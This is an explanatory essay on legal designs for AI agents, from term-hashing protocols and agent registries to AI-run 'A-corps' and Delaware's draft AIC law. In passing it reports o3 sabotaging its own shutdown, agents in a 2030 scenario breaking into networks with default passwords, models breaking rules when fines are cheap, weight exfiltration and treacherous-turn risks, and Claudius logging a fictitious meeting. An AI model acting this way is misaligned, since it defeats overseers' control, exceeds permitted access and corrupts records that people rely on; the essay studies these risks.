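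The optional entries in the Legal Context Protocol's *Schema* let a seller state whether the buyer must formally accept the terms, how and where to resolve disputes, and where to send returns.

Buyers also set rules. In the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, a company's purchasing agent accepts only American, EU or British jurisdictions. It can spend up to $10 on a single data request under the most basic arrangements. A commitment to spend $25,000 over a year exceeds the company's $10,000 limit for spending without human approval, so a person reads the terms before the agent signs. For the most demanding version of the deal, the seller must also have a returns process and use one of three approved sets of arbitration rules. With these settings, the roaster's agent would have refused the exporter's terms if they named Brazil.

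The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says that the protocol does not slow or block a deal. In the example, the buyer's own rules stop the purchase, so a purchase would not be paused if the buyer had set no rules. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) says instead that the protocol itself halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off.

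The format also uses a single jurisdiction entry for both governing law and forum. In the sample file, it reads "New York, USA". The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* treats that entry, together with the dispute method, as a choice of both. But businesses often arbitrate in one country under the law of another, and an agent would have to read the terms themselves to discover this. "EU" on a buyer's list is even vaguer, because Germany and France each have their own contract law. Separate entries for law and forum would be an easy improvement.

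### Proving which terms applied

If an exporter rewrote its terms after a sale, only the agent's saved copy would show the earlier version at the protocol's basic level. The higher levels add a hash, the kind of code that AP2 uses to detect changes to a shopping cart. According to Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, the seller sends the hash with its offer. The agent downloads the terms, computes their hash and stops if the two don't match. If they do, it saves a copy, pays, and gets a receipt containing the same hash. Because the agent checks before paying, the seller can't swap in harsher terms at the last moment.

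If the roaster and the exporter later produce different versions, an arbitrator can compute the hash of each and see which one matches the receipt. A hash can't recreate a lost document, so somebody has to keep the file. The hash also covers only that file, so if the terms refer to "the returns policy on our website", the exporter can still change the policy.

The hash also doesn't show who the exporter is. For this, the protocol relies on the website's security certificate, which often proves only that someone controls the web address. Fisher and McCormack want every agent's acts to be traceable to an identifiable person, but the protocol's only required entry doesn't include a name.

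### Did anyone accept them?

*Appendix E* compares the basic level to "browsewrap", website terms that are supposed to bind visitors because they use the site. American courts enforce such terms only if the visitor had reasonable notice of them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to send a customer to arbitration because a link to the terms at the bottom of each page was not enough notice. An agent that has downloaded the terms has had ample notice, but its user may not know the file exists. *Appendix E* acknowledges that no binding authority settles whether the user is committed to the terms.

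At a higher level, the agent signs the hash of the terms with its key. *Appendix E* concludes that the buyer can then no longer deny having consented, but this is too strong. The signature shows that the terms were accepted with the agent's key. It doesn't show whether the user had authorised the agent to accept, say, arbitration in New York, and *Appendix E* itself leaves that question open. The evidence of consent is stronger for the $25,000 deal because a person approved it.

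Enforcing an award can still depend on a signature. In 2006 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice refused to enforce an award that the trader Plexus Cotton had won in England, because the Brazilian party had not signed the arbitration clause. The coffee exporter could hardly deny terms it had published itself, but a seller with a claim against a Brazilian buyer would be unwise to rely on an agent's silent acceptance.

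### Where the dispute goes

The protocol's terms can name any court or arbitration body, not only the American Arbitration Association (AAA). A legislature can name one too, as Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies would. The AAA has an interest in sellers choosing arbitration because it charges for running cases. In its launch statement, the AAA says that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable" but makes the agreement provable.

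Arbitration, like a court order to unmask a seller, would cost too much for a dispute over a €300 hammock. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* accepts that resolving disputes afterwards is uneconomic for frequent, small purchases. It suggests, as one alternative, having trusted software compare what the seller promised with what it delivered, before or around the time of payment. That is practical for data, but physical goods may need a person to inspect them, for example by opening a sack to find the mould.

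Google, IBM and the stablecoin issuer Circle are among the founding contributors. Four Pillars notes that OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which control some of the main systems for agent payments, are not among them. Sellers don't have to publish the file, and it is useful only if there is a dispute, which is rare. OpenAI and Stripe's checkout protocol already has a field for a link to the seller's terms, so they could add a hash to it without joining. That might achieve most of the Legal Context Protocol's purpose but weaken its brand.

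### Giving the agent a legal status

The Legal Context Protocol records the terms of a deal but does not change the agent's own legal position. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, starts with the agent. Registration would create a "legal object", a record separate from the running software, just as a land register entry is separate from the field it describes. The legal object would not be a legal person.

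Each country would eventually keep the registry for agents belonging to people and companies based there. If the roaster's operator registered the agent, the record would be in Singapore, and moving the server out of Virginia wouldn't affect it. But operators could set up companies wherever registration was least demanding, particularly if states compete for AI-run firms.

A registered agent would act under contracts and policies that pair ordinary legal language with code. Software separate from the model (the paper's "legal interlock") would check each legally significant act before it happened. The interlock could allow the act, block it, refer it to a person, or pass it to the system that holds the agent's full legal record.

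In the paper's example, a company instructs Bank A's agent to pay Bank B in another country. The interlock compares the payment with the agent's limit, the client's instruction and the contract between the banks. If the amount is above the limit, the interlock must check the central record before releasing the money. Bank B's agent checks the payment against the same version of the shared terms.

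The client can revoke its instruction, which ends the agent's authority to pay. The contracts can also end an agent's authority automatically, for example after a breach or a binding ruling. Revocation would cancel the agent's credentials and any sub-agent credentials that depend on them, and other participants' software would then reject these agents. The system would record both when the authority legally ended and when the software stopped.

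The gap between those times matters because ending an agent's authority doesn't always release the principal. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English court held a man liable to a trader who had supplied his wife on credit. The man's insanity had ended her authority to buy for him, but the trader didn't know. Similarly, a principal might have to pay for what a revoked agent buys before its credential expires. The parties can agree in advance who bears this loss, but Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a registry entry would need legislation to count as notice to everyone else.

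The architecture is still a proposal. Its format for presenting an agent's authority to another organisation is unfinished, and simulations to test whether it reduces harm were still running when the paper appeared.

### Contracts that people and programs can both read

In the 1990s, the programmer Ian Grigg designed something simpler, the Ricardian contract, for a digital asset trading system called Ricardo. It is a single text document that states the issuer's promise in words a lawyer can read, with labelled entries that a program can also use. The issuer signs the document, and every payment record includes the document's hash. If an exporter issued tokens that each entitled the holder to a sack of coffee, a buyer could use the hash to find the exact promise behind a token.

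The Legal Context Protocol also links a payment to a hash, but it accepts a scanned PDF that only a language model could interpret. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture goes further than Grigg by running some terms as code, which risks a mismatch between the code and the written terms. For example, if a contract allows ten working days for delivery but the program counts calendar days, the program would mark a delivery on the twelfth calendar day as late even though the written terms allow it.

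When a contract exists in both words and code, someone has to decide in advance which version prevails. In Blycha and colleagues' design, the words prevail if the two sides' software can't run the shared clauses identically. They would also write code only for conduct that the system should require or prevent, which is sensible because programs are poor at applying terms such as "reasonable" or "best efforts". Fisher and McCormack point out that even Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in 1994, included human arbitrators in his design.

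### When the operator ignores the ruling

Suppose an arbitrator in New York orders the coffee exporter to refund the €30,000. The exporter, which operates the selling agent, ignores the award and keeps selling.

With the Legal Context Protocol, the roaster can show a Brazilian court exactly which arbitration clause the exporter published. A signed Ricardian contract would provide much the same evidence. Once the court recognises the arbitration award, officers can seize money from the exporter's bank account, but neither would help the roaster collect if the account was empty and the exporter kept its takings in a cryptocurrency wallet.

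The Autonomy Under Law Architecture could put more pressure on the exporter. Its contracts could make an unpaid award grounds for revoking the agent's legal status, after which registered buyers would refuse to deal with the exporter's agent. This assumes that someone independent controls that status, since an exporter running its own system could decline to process the revocation. The registrar could refuse to register the exporter again, but the owners might form a new company. Buyers who don't check registration would keep dealing with the agent. Losing future customers would hurt the exporter, but the roaster still wouldn't get its money back.

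The roaster would have done better to put the €30,000 in escrow until an inspector had seen the beans. It could then have recovered the money without seizing anything in Brazil.

### Assets that are nowhere in particular

Locating the exporter's cryptocurrency is a further problem, because a blockchain isn't in any one country. The Law Commission of England and Wales, the official body that recommends changes to the law, has been working on this. Its earlier work led to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which confirms that a digital asset can be property even if it doesn't fit the traditional categories. The Act doesn't specify which country's courts or law should deal with a cross-border dispute.

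In a 2025 consultation paper, the Commission proposed letting English courts order people abroad, such as the operators of a cryptocurrency exchange, to disclose information at the start of an investigation. Victims often don't know where to sue until they know who has the money. Such an order wouldn't help if the money is in a wallet whose owner holds the keys.

Some systems are so decentralised that no country has a better claim than another to have its law apply. For these, the Commission provisionally suggested that courts stop looking for one national law and ask what the parties could legitimately have expected, including from any terms they accepted. Terms published through the Legal Context Protocol would be useful evidence of those expectations. But a choice of New York law binds only the people who agreed to it, so if the exporter passed the roaster's coins to a third party, the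 clause wouldn't settle who owned them.

### When the consumer never agreed

The hammock buyer instead complains that their agent accepted a clause requiring arbitration in New York, which they never saw and would have rejected. PYMNTS reports that retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

American law can be hard on such buyers. *Appendix E* relies on *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), in which a couple from Washington State bought cruise tickets through a travel agent. The tickets arrived after the couple had paid and contained a clause requiring passengers to sue in Florida. One of the couple was injured on board, and the Supreme Court enforced the clause.

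The clause would probably fail in Germany, where a consumer must generally sign an arbitration agreement personally, in a document that contains nothing else. An agent's signature on a shop's full terms meets neither condition. *Appendix E* accepts that consumer law can override what the parties agreed.

None of the three designs can turn an agent's acceptance into the user's informed consent. A Ricardian contract is readable, but people often skip terms they could read. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture could refer an unusual clause to the user, but someone shopping at a hundred sites would soon approve such requests without reading them. The buyer's rules in the Legal Context Protocol are more promising, because an agent can read every shop's terms and avoid shops that require arbitration abroad. This would help ordinary users only if the companies that provide agents made it the default,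 and those companies may prefer not to turn away sellers.

Keeping the right to sue in Hamburg would also help the hammock buyer little, since enforcing a €300 judgment in Brazil would cost far more than €300. If the hammock was torn and the agent had paid by card, a chargeback would be a more realistic way to recover the money.

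## The algorithmic corporation: a company owned by people and run by AIs

The registries, spending limits and contract terms described so far all lead back to a person or company behind the agent. That is little help to a victim if the person or company has no money, and it won't prevent harm that they couldn't have foreseen. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes another possible defendant, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which is a company that people own and AIs run. A victim could sue the A-corp and collect from its assets. The paper also predicts that the threat of losing those assets would change how the AIs behave.

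### Which AI broke into the network?

The article opens with a story set in 2030. A Claude app offers to speed up a slow home internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some test the network, while others consult a service built on GPT-7. A group of small Qwen models examines the router and other access points nearby, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that the connection could be 60% better, and the user doesn't ask for details.

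Three months later, FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, after one or more AIs logged in with default passwords. The user asks Claude to investigate. Claude finds that the Qwen models had consulted MeshBoost, a network-mapping service, and that something calling itself a particular build of Claude had approved one of the routes. Nobody admits to running that build, and the Qwen models no longer exist.

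Thin identity would link the break-in to a human. A criminal may have told a GPT-7 agent to set a trap that an innocent Claude fell into, or someone at MeshBoost may have carelessly let it list private routers as public. In either case, investigators need a person to question or sue, and a registry of agents and their principals could identify one.

Thick identity concerns the AIs themselves. The original Claude and its copies might be one actor or eighteen, and the GPT-7 and Qwen models might belong to the same actor or to others. How they are grouped matters if the law penalises an AI directly, because the penalty has to reach whatever made the decision.

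Arbel and colleagues use a pair of twins, Anna and Betty, to explain the difficulty. Betty breaks the law and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't stop her. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, or hand her own money to Betty before a court can seize it, so the court has to punish both. How to count the twins depends on what they want, and Arbel and colleagues think the same is true of the eighteen Claudes.

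### Why suing people may not be enough

An agent's owner may be abroad, dead or broke, but the paper's main argument is about owners who are easy to find and did nothing wrong. If a Walmart employee commits a murder for private reasons, the company may have been unable to foresee it. The law punishes the employee, who could have prevented the crime by not committing it. Similarly, a user can choose an agent carefully and still be unable to predict all its decisions. Monitoring every decision would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

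The next step in the argument is that penalties can influence an AI. When a tool is slow or expensive, an agent looks for another way to do its task. On this argument, it would probably respond the same way if breaking the law meant losing resources it needs. The penalty has to make the AI's own goal harder to achieve, and the AI has to know about the penalty.

### Owners, keys and permissions

An algorithmic corporation (A-corp) would be a legal person, like an ordinary company. Its owners would have to be identifiable humans, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record. Many US states don't require limited liability companies (LLCs) to disclose this much about their ownership.

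Every act of the A-corp would have to carry a digital certificate unique to it. The owner would give the master key for these certificates to an AI manager. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a shorter account by the same authors, has the government issue the key when someone forms the company.

The manager could then issue limited permissions to other AIs. In the network story, one copy of Claude could inspect the settings but not change them, another could spend up to $100, and the Qwen models could only take notes on nearby routers. A bank would check the permission without working out whether today's copy of Claude was the one it dealt with yesterday. The signatures would also link each act to the master key, and through it to the owner.

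A national registry would hold the A-corp's public keys and the names of its owners. Like the agent profiles in the workshop's design, it could also list what each agent may do, such as make commitments of up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. This would solve the earlier problem of an agent that books a $900 flight despite a $300 limit, because the airline's software would check the limit before accepting the booking.

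When a certificate is valid, however, the A-corp has to accept the consequences of the AI's actions. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the scope of the job, but an A-corp could not argue this about its AIs, because the law would not recognise them as separate from the company.

The certificate works less well for break-ins. Arbel and colleagues write that, without a certificate, the A-corp has legally "done nothing". That rule is sensible for contracts, but an agent breaking into a computer has no reason to sign what it does, and a router with a default password will let it in without a certificate. The trail of permissions might show which A-corp hired the agent. For unsigned acts, courts would probably need another rule, such as holding an A-corp responsible for any agent running on computing power it paid for.

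### Why the authors want to make it compulsory

Sellers and lenders would have a reason to ask for certificates because they might need to sue. Arbel and colleagues don't think this would bring enough agents into the system. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI, so had no chance to ask for a certificate. A dishonest agent can present a fake certificate, a buyer of illegal goods prefers not to see a real one, and many ordinary businesses would rather avoid the cost of checking.

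They would therefore eventually require agents to act through a registered A-corp for economically significant actions. Businesses would have to check the registration, and one that didn't might share liability for harm the agent caused. The owner's name would normally stay hidden from the seller, as in the workshop's identifier design. A lighter version of the law would apply only to areas such as finance, health care and driving. Either version would mainly catch the law-abiding, a weakness it shares with the rule that Cowen and Pearson explored for untethered agents.

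### Who pays when the A-corp can't

Owners of an A-corp would normally have limited liability. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, says the lack of it held back early businesses. Investors who could lose everything they owned wanted close control, so companies rarely had more than a handful of owners and struggled to pay for large projects. Arbel and colleagues hope that limited liability will encourage people to use A-corps. They add that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented doesn't make that harm less likely.

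Brakel (2026) objects in *Should AIs be people too?* that a firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm would not take in its own name, and let it fail. Hadfield and colleagues raise the same concern. The A-corp's designers reply that courts can already make owners pay if they gave a company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the harm would also be liable, as would anyone who negligently created the AI. The designers want courts to use these rules aggressively, and would consider unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

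Those rules would cover the worst abuses. But a victim would have to win a separate argument against the owner, and a company that a judge considers adequately funded can still be unable to pay a large claim.

A lack of money also weakens deterrence. A company that can lose only its own assets gains, on average, from a harmful act when:

gain > *p* × min(*D*, *A*)

Here *p* is the chance that the company will have to pay, *D* is the damages and *A* is the assets a court could seize. The "min" means that the company loses the smaller of *D* and *A*. Suppose an A-corp could save $3,000 by selling phone chargers without testing them, with a 30% chance of having to pay $50,000 for a fire. If it has $5,000 in assets, its expected loss is 30% of $5,000, or $1,500, so it gains by skipping the tests. If it has $50,000, its expected loss is $15,000, so testing is the better choice financially. A capital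 requirement would therefore help the A-corp's central idea work, and Delaware's draft law includes one.

### Would AIs organise themselves into lasting units?

Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to decide for themselves, without outside direction, which of them belong together in an A-corp. Their reason, which they call the resource constraint thesis, is that an AI needs resources to pursue any goal, above all compute (the processing power it runs on). If A-corps hold those resources, an AI manager has to protect its A-corp to achieve anything.

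The manager will then be careful about sharing control. In the authors' example, one Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul Claude holds the key. It might let the other research car services to the airport, and give it more to do if it proves reliable. It would give broad powers only to AIs it was confident shared its goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will waste their money and close. The authors call A-corps "markets for personal identity" and argue that, over time, the survivors will be companies with stable goals, and that the law can treat each as a single actor without knowing how many AIs are inside.

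The argument depends on the manager having a goal that will still require money later. An AI running a vending business fits this description well, but one that only has to book a flight may not be affected by a fine that arrives after the flight. The manager also has to know its own goals and judge those of other AIs. Arbel and colleagues accept that it may be bad at both, and rely on competition if it is.

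In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they read that the computer held their only copy, so some may treat a surviving copy as a form of their own survival. This is some reason to expect copies of one model to cooperate, but an A-corp could contain models from several companies.

Shared goals do not guarantee good monitoring either, so an A-corp could be united and still be easy to cheat. In Project Vend, nothing suggests that the AI manager and the shopkeeper had different goals, but customers talked both of them into bad deals.

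A lawsuit can take years, and by the time it ends the owner may have replaced the AI managing the company several times. The victim can still collect, because the A-corp continues through these changes. But the threat of a lawsuit can deter the original manager only if it cares about the company's future after its own replacement. Arbel and colleagues think competition will favour AIs that do. They also suggest training AIs as members of A-corps, which seems more promising because a developer could correct bad behaviour before any real company failed.

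Relying on competition alone would be expensive for outsiders. When a badly run A-corp goes out of business, its suppliers and victims may go unpaid. Competition also rewards profit, including profit from breaking the law without getting caught. If courts rarely caught price cartels like those in Andon Labs' vending simulations, an A-corp run by a more ruthless model would be more likely to survive, and its goals might be very stable.

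An AI could also try to leave by copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a server outside the A-corp. The paper compares such a copy to DNA in a test tube, since it can do nothing until it gets compute. The paper predicts that sellers of compute will prefer customers they can sue. But a seller paid in advance in stablecoins has less need to sue, and x402 already allows such sales.

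The human owner can leave more easily. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might take the A-corp's money out as dividends and close it. Courts can reverse some withdrawals that cheat creditors, but an AI that expects to lose the money anyway has less reason to protect it from lawsuits. This is awkward for the theory, because penalising the AI matters most when its goals differ from its owner's, which is also when the owner is most likely to shut the company down. They suggest that an owner with a profitable A-corp might instead let the AI spend part of the earnings on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

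### Evidence on deterring AIs

Brakel doubts that taking money from an AI is anything like fining a person, or that the threat of shutdown works like the threat of prison. Arbel and colleagues respond to the related criticism that they treat AIs as human. They claim only that AIs behave as if they had goals, and point out that even *E. coli* bacteria move towards nutrients and away from toxins. They have also built an online simulation where readers can change the legal incentives and see how language models react. Experiments can test this claim about behaviour, and other researchers' results are mixed.

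Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a printer toner supplier for a company. A state rule required suppliers to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the models obeyed it every time.

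The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Breaking the rule now made financial sense, since it saved $2,400 for certain. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, while five models still complied every time. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%. So some models respond to the size and likelihood of penalties, as the A-corp theory requires, but a weak penalty can be worse than none because those models treat it as a price.

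Other pressures could outweigh the fine. In one version, the prompt described the regulation without commanding anything, and the researchers added a board policy of putting cost first. Five of the models then complied no more than 4% of the time, however large the fine. The employer would have paid the fine in all these tests, so the results don't show how an AI would act to protect resources it needed itself.

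Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, punished the agents directly. The ten agents in their simulated town all ran on a Grok model and could steal from, threaten or hit one another. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction. In the runs where agents could report from anywhere, the punished agent committed another crime after 49 of 57 sanctions, typically one simulated hour later.

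Of the sanctions, 54 went to one agent, Anchor, whose instructions were to create conflict, so this result is weaker evidence against deterrence than it appears. Anchor treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. This is consistent with the theory that a penalty works only if it interferes with the AI's goal. It also shows that a court would need to know something about that goal to choose an effective penalty.

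The other agents may have responded to enforcement. In an earlier set of runs, they committed 39 crimes when there was no enforcement, 18 when a report might lead to a sanction, and 9 when a signed record could prove every genuine report. Each figure covers only five runs, and the runs varied a lot. The researchers were also testing their own record-keeping system. Neither experiment let companies compete and fail, so neither tests the claim that competition would form AIs into lasting units.

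### Money, power and bankruptcy

Some AI researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. An A-corp could help such an AI gather money. Arbel and colleagues reply that the AI would gather money anyway, and that a court can see and seize what an A-corp owns. They add that a legal way to earn makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to stop an AI that threatened the trade they depend on. But seizure may come too late, because a court has no grounds to seize anything while the AI is behaving well.

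The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a broader attack in June 2026, after Argentina's president, Javier Milei, defended his government's bill for AI-run companies. According to the Buenos Aires Times (2026), Harari wrote that legal personhood would give AI agents "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues responded on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that agents are entering those systems with or without personhood. They argue that registration, named owners and certificates that the state can revoke would at least make the agents visible.

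That is a reasonable answer about access, but Harari had another objection. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) quotes his argument that bankruptcy is like death for an AI chief executive, which would presumably "do anything to avoid that fate". The resource constraint thesis relies on the same motive, which should make an A-corp careful when it has plenty of money. When it is nearly broke, *A* in the formula above is close to zero, so it has little to lose from a lawsuit and a lot to gain from a risky or illegal deal. Human directors face this temptation too, but a court can ban or imprison them. The registry could suspend an A-corp's certificate when its assets fall below a set level, while it still has enough to lose.

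A-corps might also become a problem if they succeeded so well that they owned much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and voters could keep them out of critical sectors. Both measures depend on people keeping control of politics. Brakel points out that AIs with a right to free speech could flood public debate. They could also sue to overturn even modest safeguards, such as labels on AI-generated content.

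An A-corp doesn't need such rights to pay for a broken router. Under the article's proposal, A-corps could at minimum own property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits, and lawmakers would decide on any other rights. The law professor Nadia Batenka makes a similar case for granting AIs rights on a "sliding scale", according to *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*. A legislature could let A-corps sign leases but forbid them to fund election campaigns.

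Hadfield and colleagues question whether agents need personhood. They accept that a business might be more willing to deal with an AI-run company it could sue for breach of contract. But a business can already sue an ordinary company that uses AI agents. Lawmakers could also require ordinary companies to name their owners and have their agents sign every deal, which would provide much of the A-corp's traceability while leaving people in charge.

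### Bayern's company with no members

In 2015 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American business law already let software control a company. A person forms an LLC and writes an operating agreement (the company's internal rules) that says the company will do whatever a certain program decides. The person then withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members (owners) and the program in effect controlling its property and contracts.

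The dispute is about whether the LLC would continue to exist without members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for many state laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can replace, because it is not among the rules that the act says an agreement may not change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about the legal status of autonomous systems, disagrees. The act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it would be strange for that agreement to keep a company in existence when it has no members. Legislators who set a 90-day limit presumably also expected an empty company to close.

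Bayern has suggested avoiding the problem with two LLCs that own each other, so that each always has a member. A judge could accept this as following the letter of the statute or dismiss it as a sham.

Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, called for a ban on companies run by algorithms. Arbel and colleagues say he thought such companies would be useful mostly for crime and feared they would move to wherever the rules were weakest. They reply that a country could refuse unregistered companies access to its markets and computing power. They also cite Wyoming and Tennessee, which already recognise organisations that make decisions through software, but they want A-corps to avoid the anonymity those organisations often have.

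The A-corp differs from Bayern's design mainly in having human owners. A victim could sue a memberless LLC and seize its assets. If those didn't cover the damages, there would be no owner to pursue, only the person who set up the company and left.

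## Delaware's draft law: an AI-run company with required capital

A draft law in Delaware would let an AI agent run a company, as in an A-corp, and require the owner to keep enough money in the company to meet claims. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) calls such a company an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised 30-month trial in which the state exempts chosen firms from some of its rules.

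The draft is dated 2 June 2026. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who helped to study the idea, told Spotlight Delaware that lawmakers would not consider it until 2027. Because the draft imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

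### Why Delaware wants it

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, founder of the AI company Norm Ai, made the public case for the proposal in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail. They expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach if the United States gives such companies no accountable way to operate. A legal entity would give people someone to sue. They add that the modern corporation was also controversial at first.

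The warning about moving offshore is a weak argument for a voluntary trial. An operator who wants to stay anonymous won't apply to a programme that requires its name, criminal record and proof of funds, so lawmakers would learn little about such operators from a good result. The argument for a trial is stronger for honest firms that are unsure whether an AI can legally manage a company.

Existing law usually holds an agent's user to the deals the agent makes. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the draft, therefore went too far when he said in June that no clear party is accountable when an agent's deal goes wrong.

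Norm Ai has a commercial interest in the plan. It leads a partnership with the state to work out how businesses would use AICs. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that the company sells AI compliance software, and businesses that must record everything an agent does would be natural customers. Fortune first published the commentary as *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, then dropped the company's name from the headline the next day. The main drafter of the law was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington. Spotlight Delaware could not immediately establish whether any large company had asked for it.

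The state would benefit too, since taxes and fees on companies bring it more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". As Secretary of State, she would also run the trial and chair the committee that admits companies. She would decide how much capital each AIC needs, and a low requirement would attract more applicants.

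In October 2026 James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he warned the inquiry could lead to federal limits on such state projects.

### Getting into the trial

Suppose a Delaware company that sells used restaurant equipment wants an AI agent to run part of its business through a new company, Ovenbird AIC. In its application to the state, the parent company would have to describe the risks to customers and the public, explain how it would end the test, and swear that it can shut the agent down. It would also list every Delaware rule it wants to be exempt from.

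A committee of ten would decide, normally within 30 days. Its voting members would be the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the state's AI Commission and six appointees, including two lawyers and two people with experience of AI. A state agency could veto an exemption from any rule it enforces. No exemption could cover criminal or consumer protection law. Callahan and another member of his committee told Spotlight Delaware that they could not predict which exemptions companies would want.

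Nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit or reject an applicant. The Chief Justice's vote (or a designee's) is also awkward because the state's Supreme Court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery, where disputes over AICs' transactions would go.

Ovenbird could do business only with "entities", which the draft defines to exclude individuals. It could sell an oven to a restaurant company, but not to a cook who trades in her own name. This protects consumers, but the trial would produce no evidence about how AICs treat them.

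### An AI manager and its log

Once the committee approves, the parent creates Ovenbird by filing a short certificate. The certificate names the parent as Ovenbird's only member, or owner, and states Ovenbird's purpose. It also names a registered agent, a firm with a staffed Delaware office that accepts legal papers. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, so nobody could use the draft law to create Bayern's company with no members.

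The certificate must state that an AI agent manages the business, but not which one. A separate operating agreement, which the parent doesn't have to publish, summarises the agent's structure, abilities and training. The parent can replace the AI without changing this agreement as long as the summary is still correct. A restaurant would therefore know which company it was dealing with, but might never learn that the AI it negotiated with last month had been replaced.

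The agent must make a signed record of every action it takes. The parent has to keep Ovenbird's records for at least two years after the trial and show them to the Secretary of State on request. The public can't obtain the state's copies.

The draft allows the agent to write its own log. In Project Vend, the agent Claudius recorded a meeting that never happened, and signing that entry would not have made it true. The committee could fix this by requiring, as a condition of admission, that separate software write the log.

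### What an AI is presumed to know

In Quoine, the Singapore court looked at what the programmer knew, a test that helps little when no programmer chose the terms. Under the Delaware draft, a court would presume that both the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent possesses, retains "or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

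Suppose an AIC had sold the $20 camera lens for $5,000. If its agent had noted the buyer's confusion in the log, a court would presume that the AIC knew about it. Even without that note, the agent probably learned the usual price of these lenses in training, so a court could presume that it knew something was wrong. The buyer would have a much better chance of undoing the sale than under the Singapore majority's test.

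The presumption may go too far, because a model trained on millions of documents can derive many facts. It might be able to work out from chemistry papers that an oven's coating gives off a harmful gas, even if no person had noticed and nobody had asked. "Presumed" suggests that Ovenbird could try to prove otherwise, but the draft doesn't specify how. Ovenbird might test the model on the question if it still had a copy, but the draft doesn't expressly require anyone to keep one.

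### Where customers would have to sue

Before dealing with a restaurant, Ovenbird must disclose its parent's name and contact details, its registration number and the date the test ends. It must also state that the state does not endorse it and that its parent has a liability shield, and explain how to complain.

The restaurant must also be told that by going ahead it accepts the Court of Chancery as the only forum for a dispute about the deal. This is Delaware's main court for company disputes, where judges who know company law well decide cases without a jury. But a restaurant in Ohio with a faulty $900 fryer would spend more on a Delaware lawsuit than the fryer is worth. If the restaurant uses its own AI agent, perhaps no person there will have read the disclosure. A Delaware statute also can't force a foreign court to turn a case away.

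The Chancery rule does not bind people who made no deal with Ovenbird, such as the owner of a website that its agent crashes. The website's owner can at least sue Ovenbird's parent in Delaware, because the parent has consented in advance to lawsuits there over Ovenbird's business.

### Suspending and dissolving an AIC

The Secretary of State could suspend the trial immediately, or order Ovenbird dissolved, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the parent was breaking the law, deceiving customers or letting Ovenbird act outside its stated purpose. The parent could appeal only to the committee she chairs. The process is fast, which suits software, but the state relies on the parent to turn the agent off because it can't do so itself.

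The Secretary, the Attorney General or a creditor could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that breaks the law, acts outside its purpose, lacks enough capital or has had no AI agent for 30 days. A creditor would struggle to prove a lack of capital in advance, because the draft gives creditors no right to see the accounts.

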